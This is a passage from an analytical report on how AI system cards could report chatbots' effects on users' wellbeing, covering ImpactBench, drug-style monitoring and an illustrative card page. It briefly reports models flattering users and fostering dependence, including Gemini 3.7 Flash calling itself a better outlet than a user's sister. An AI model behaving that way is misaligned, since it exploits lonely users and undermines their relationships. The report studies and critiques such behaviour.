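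*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar name, assembles this kind of record automatically. It combined about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its software flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, shows whether the developer or an outsider ran each test, and warns when two scores aren't comparable. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. These disagreements are a reason for caution about the emotional reliance scores in OpenAI's cards, which come from OpenAI alone.

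A poor evaluation can look good if its form is complete. If a company listed its judge, prompts, settings and number of conversations, the software would flag little as missing, even if the simulated users behaved nothing like real lonely people. Neither format has an obvious place for a study of people. Evaluation Cards attaches every score to a model, a benchmark and a metric, but a six-month study of people may involve several models and no benchmark. In an EvalCard, a company's study of its own users would probably go in the footnotes.

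### ImpactBench and its nutrition label

A team led by the MIT Media Lab launched the *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* in October 2026. It covers much more of users' lives than the system cards do, with 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Of the metrics, 460 measure positive behaviors, such as encouraging people to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 measure negative ones, such as excessive flattery.

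Suppose the metric is whether a model helps people make their own decisions. An AI model writes three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. In one, a learner must choose between a design course and a programming course. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the learner, asks the model under test to choose for him, and mentions on the third turn that enrolment is about to close. After at most six turns, an automated judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, decides from the conversation whether the model invited him to weigh the options himself. The model passes a positive metric if the measured behaviour occurred and a negative one if it didn't.

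Each of the ten models had six conversations per metric, for a total of 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of the conversations that tested for that. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided undesirable behaviour 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated user complained about a sister's unwanted advice and pressed Gemini 3.7 Flash to compare itself with her. The model called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

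These rates come from conversations designed to provoke failures, so they don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Some are also based on few conversations. For example, models gave emotional support without signs of dependence, such as claims of affection, 20 percentage points less often to teenagers than to adults. With 30 conversations in each group, that is a difference of six conversations.

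#### How the label gets its grades

The AI Nutrition Label turns a model's results into letter grades, one for each category and one overall. The overall score matches the share of all its conversations that a model passed. This is the calculation for two of the models:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the 460 positive metrics | 74.9% | 73.0% |
| Passed on the 349 negative metrics | 66.3% | 63.6% |
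| Passed on all 809 | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| Overall score on the label | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Overall grade | B− | C+ |
| Average pass rate if every benchmark counts equally | 65.4% | 65.4% |

Luna gets the better grade because benchmarks with more metrics count for more. The largest, a list of chatbot harms from Stanford, has 149 metrics, while the benchmark for emotional dependence has 15 and counts for about a tenth as much. If every benchmark counts equally, the two models tie. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains that the project doesn't impose a single weighting on readers, but calculating an overall grade requires choosing one.

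Combining positive and negative metrics also makes the overall score hard to interpret. A model that gave a blank response to every message would do nothing harmful or helpful, but it would score about 0.43, close to the roughly 0.47 scored by DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest of the ten. The category grades are more useful because they separate the two kinds of metric.

The choice of judge is another problem, since Luna graded its own conversations as well as the other models' and came second. When the team compared Luna's verdicts with those of outside experts, a majority of the experts agreed with Luna in 83.3% of cases. This supports the judge's general reliability, but an overall rate can't show whether Luna grades its own conversations more leniently. The experts also disagreed among themselves. Two experts chose the same verdict only 44.4% of the time on whether a model had supported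 a learner's thinking step by step. All ten models failed every negative test on a benchmark about interfering with people's plans, and the team wants to check its criteria before attributing the failures to the models.

Even with a perfect judge, MIT Media Lab's *AI Nutrition Label* would measure only a model's behaviour. The lab describes the scores as "not direct measures of downstream effects on users" and calls linking them to real outcomes an essential next step. Two studies cited on the label's web page suggest that the scores may track some outcomes better than others. In one three-week study, sycophantic AI made people's real-world social interactions feel less satisfying, which is a good reason to take a poor sycophancy grade seriously. In the other, personalised learning material made people more motivated, but their vocabulary scores were about the same as with standard examples,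 so a model could earn a high grade for supporting learning without teaching its users more words.

ImpactBench would still add a lot to a system card because it gives several companies' models the same test, counts benefits as well as harms, and lets readers read the transcripts behind a grade.

### Figures from real use

In October 2025, Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, proposed in *The New York Times* that the company publish its mental health figures regularly, perhaps every quarter. OpenAI had just released its estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a crisis in a given week. It gave no earlier figures, so readers couldn't tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

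A regular series would help only if readers could separate changes in users from changes in method. Suppose the share of users who seem emotionally attached to ChatGPT rose from 0.15% to 0.20%, which would be 400,000 more people out of 800 million. More users might have become attached, or OpenAI might have built a more sensitive detector. When statistical agencies change their method, they calculate the figure with both the old and new methods for a while, and OpenAI could do the same.

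Adler's proposal would take little extra work, because OpenAI already has the detectors. It would also let everyone see a sudden jump after an update. But attachment could rise because lonely people started using ChatGPT or because ChatGPT made people lonely, so the series could help researchers decide what to study but wouldn't show the cause.

#### Access for outside researchers

Readers have to trust figures that only the company can calculate. Transluce reduced this problem in its August 2026 evaluation by signing legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it published the template for those agreements. The anonymised usage data it received from OpenAI and Anthropic is now a public dataset called MHUsage.

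Transluce also published a disclosure that follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The disclosure sets out conditions that could affect Transluce's independence, its access and the openness of its results. Such conditions, like Anthropic's right to edit METR's summary in the Opus 5.5 card, can change how much weight a finding deserves.

MHUsage covers exposure but does not record how people were doing six months later. Under a similar agreement, the company could invite a random sample of users to take part, and an outside team could survey those who agreed, keep the individual answers to itself and publish the totals. The company would not control the questions or the decision to publish.

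#### Monitoring on the model of drug safety

Regulators approve drugs after trials that are too small to detect rare side effects. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a seizure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, by a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence. Similarly, if a trial of 3,000 chatbot users found no cases of psychosis, there could still be as many as 800,000 cases among 800 million users.

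Drug regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approving them. Since 1964, following the thalidomide disaster, British doctors have reported suspected side effects through the Yellow Card scheme, and patients can now do so too. Analysts look for suspicious patterns in the reports and test them with proper studies, and the regulator can change a drug's warnings or withdraw it.

A similar scheme for chatbots could collect reports from clinicians, families and users. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about a chatbot's voice mode mentioned mania, compared with 10 of 1,000 about text. The difference would give the company a reason to study voice mode next, though it wouldn't prove that voice is more dangerous, because people with mania may prefer to talk. A published list of such signals would let outsiders ask what the company had found. Existing laws require reports of only the most serious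 incidents, and regulators receive most of those reports in confidence.

The comparison with drugs has limits. A chatbot's behavior may change within a month, whereas a pill's ingredients stay the same. Doctors usually know which drugs their patients take, but few ask about chatbots. Reports also increase after a news story, so their number is a poor guide to how common a problem is. Reporting schemes work best for sudden, striking events and are likely to miss gradual changes, such as a person seeing friends a little less often over several months.

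### Cards that lay readers can use

Better figures won't help many users if only specialists can understand them. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem by studying an interactive card with 30 participants. They first showed mock-ups to ten experts in AI, language technology and ethics, then tested a working version with analysts who use models in their jobs but have no training in building them. The card described a model that labels sentences as positive or negative, and readers could type in their own sentences, upload data and choose groups to compare.

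The experts thought an ordinary model card read like the summary of an academic paper, and that terms such as "precision" and "recall" would confuse most people. Definitions alone wouldn't solve this. One expert said, "Help me understand why this matters." Others wanted the card to suggest what to look at, since newcomers don't know which questions to ask. Readers of the interactive card might also not notice which parts they could use.

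Trying out a model works well for judging a single answer, but it can't show a mother how six months of answers would affect her son. An interactive card could let her choose an age group and an amount of use, then show what studies have found about the effects on such users and how certain the findings are. For a 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot for two hours a day, the card might show that nobody has studied such children, which would be useful to know before she decides how much to let him use it.

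A nutrition label is quicker to read, but its overall grades can mislead someone who reads no further. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) gives the example of a parent who uses ImpactBench's label to choose a homework helper. Judging by the overall grades alone, the parent would prefer GPT-5.6 Luna (B−) to Claude Sonnet 5 (C+). But for promoting learning and skills, Luna gets an F and Sonnet a D−. It is unclear whether parents would read that far, and Crisan and colleagues studied only experts and professional analysts.

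### An illustrative page for a system card

A system card could report effects on users in one page. The example below is an illustration, and no company has published it. Its figures come from Anthropic's survey of Claude users, which ran from March to September 2026.

**Illustration: effects on users**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | 2,192 Claude users who volunteered. No children, and nobody who had stopped using Claude before March |
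| Exposure | Time on Claude.ai, days active and number of conversations, from Anthropic's records. Time on other chatbots: **empty** |
| Instrument | Anthropic's own questions on life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Internal consistency 0.60 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect |
| Effect size, with uncertainty | **Empty.** Felt capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and the other three measures did not change significantly. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this was due to Claude |
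| Subgroups | Ages 18 to 24: felt capability fell by 0.27 points. People in a mental health crisis: **empty** |
| Follow-up | Six months. 624 people, or 28%, answered the second survey |
| Not measured | What people can do without AI, and how the 1,568 people who dropped out were doing |

The most important field is empty even though Anthropic surveyed more than 2,000 people. Readers will easily notice this on the page, but in a long report they can easily mistake the 0.09-point fall for harm that Claude did, or the three flat lines for proof that it did none.

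Zhao and colleagues' trial would leave different gaps. It randomly assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks, so its result could fill the field for effect size. But it followed them for only two weeks after they went back to AI, and it tested the effect of giving up AI assistants in general rather than one company's product.

Filling every field would take a larger study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 points between two groups, a study would need about 950 people in each group at the end, assuming scores have a standard deviation of 0.7. If only 28% of participants stayed, as in Anthropic's survey, it would have to start with about 6,700 people in total. Companies with hundreds of millions of users can find that many volunteers, and could pay them to stay.

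### Five objections

#### Privacy

To fill in the page, a company would have to link people's chat records to answers about their mental state, and some users would reasonably refuse. Publishing only averages could still reveal one person's score. If a company reported an average wellbeing score of 3.50 for all 40 teenagers in a study and 3.55 for the 39 who were not in crisis, anyone could work out that the remaining teenager scored 1.55. Companies can prevent this by leaving out small groups, but these are often the people most at risk.

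An outside team can reduce the danger by holding the data, and participants can report their own hours of use instead of sharing their logs. Both solutions lose some detail, which weakens the entries for exposure and subgroups but doesn't justify leaving out the whole page.

#### Cause and effect

A developer may fear that a page like this will get it blamed for everything that happens to its users. If 5% of them become depressed in a year, journalists may attribute every case to the chatbot. A comparison group guards against this, and developers can create one by running experiments, as they already do whenever they give a new version to some users first.

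A company could delay a feature such as memory or break reminders for a random half of the volunteers in a study, then compare how the two halves were doing three months later. This would measure the effect of the feature rather than the whole chatbot, but the feature is the part the company can change. However, no ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal people to a version they expected to be worse, so evidence on the most serious harms will have to come mostly from monitoring.

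#### Gaming of the measure

Once a wellbeing score affects a company's reputation, the company will want to raise it, and could do so without helping anyone. Suppose 900 users rate their lives at 4 out of 5 and 100 lonely users rate theirs at 2, for an average of 3.80. If half of the lonely users leave, the average among those who remain rises to 3.89, though nobody is happier. To detect this, a study has to follow the people who leave.

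Flattery could also distort survey answers. A chatbot that constantly praised its users might make them feel more capable while their skills declined, and a survey of how capable they felt would show an improvement. Tests of what people can do without AI are harder to inflate.

The company could also look at several results and report only the most flattering. Medical researchers guard against this by publicly registering their plans before a study begins. The framework behind Evaluation Cards includes such plans, although Reuel and colleagues leave the details to separate registration systems. Gaming is probably a worse problem for existing test scores, because a company can train a model on a benchmark's criteria but has no comparable way to make its users less lonely.

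#### Disagreement over what wellbeing is

The experts who reviewed ImpactBench's metrics questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful, and whether friends known only online count as "real-world" connection. People from different cultures or with different temperaments would answer these questions differently. For example, a widow who enjoys talking to a chatbot in the evenings may object to a researcher classifying those conversations as harmful.

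This is a strong reason not to reduce wellbeing to one number. The illustrative page reports each measure separately, so a reader who cares about skills can ignore life satisfaction. Some outcomes are also uncontroversial, since hardly anyone thinks it is good for a person to attempt suicide, lose a job or regret having cut off a brother. Measuring effects can also settle some disputes that scoring behaviour can't. For example, experts may disagree about whether a chatbot should use pet names, but a trial could show whether using them leads people to see their friends less.

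#### Models replaced before the results arrive

The survey behind the illustrative page began in March 2026, and Anthropic had released several new models by the time it published the results in December. A card for one of those new models could not present the figures as results for that model. The problem gets worse when a company removes an old model from its app, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because nobody can then run a new study of that product.

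A company could attach the page to the product instead of the model and update it on a fixed schedule. If it recruited 1,000 volunteers every month and surveyed each group again six months later, it would have a new result every month from the seventh month on. With a major update about every ten weeks, each result would cover three or four versions, and records of who used which version, and when, would help separate the versions' effects. A new model's card would carry the latest results from its predecessors, labelled as such, alongside its own test scores. If a later group fared worse than earlier ones, the company would know which updates to examine first.
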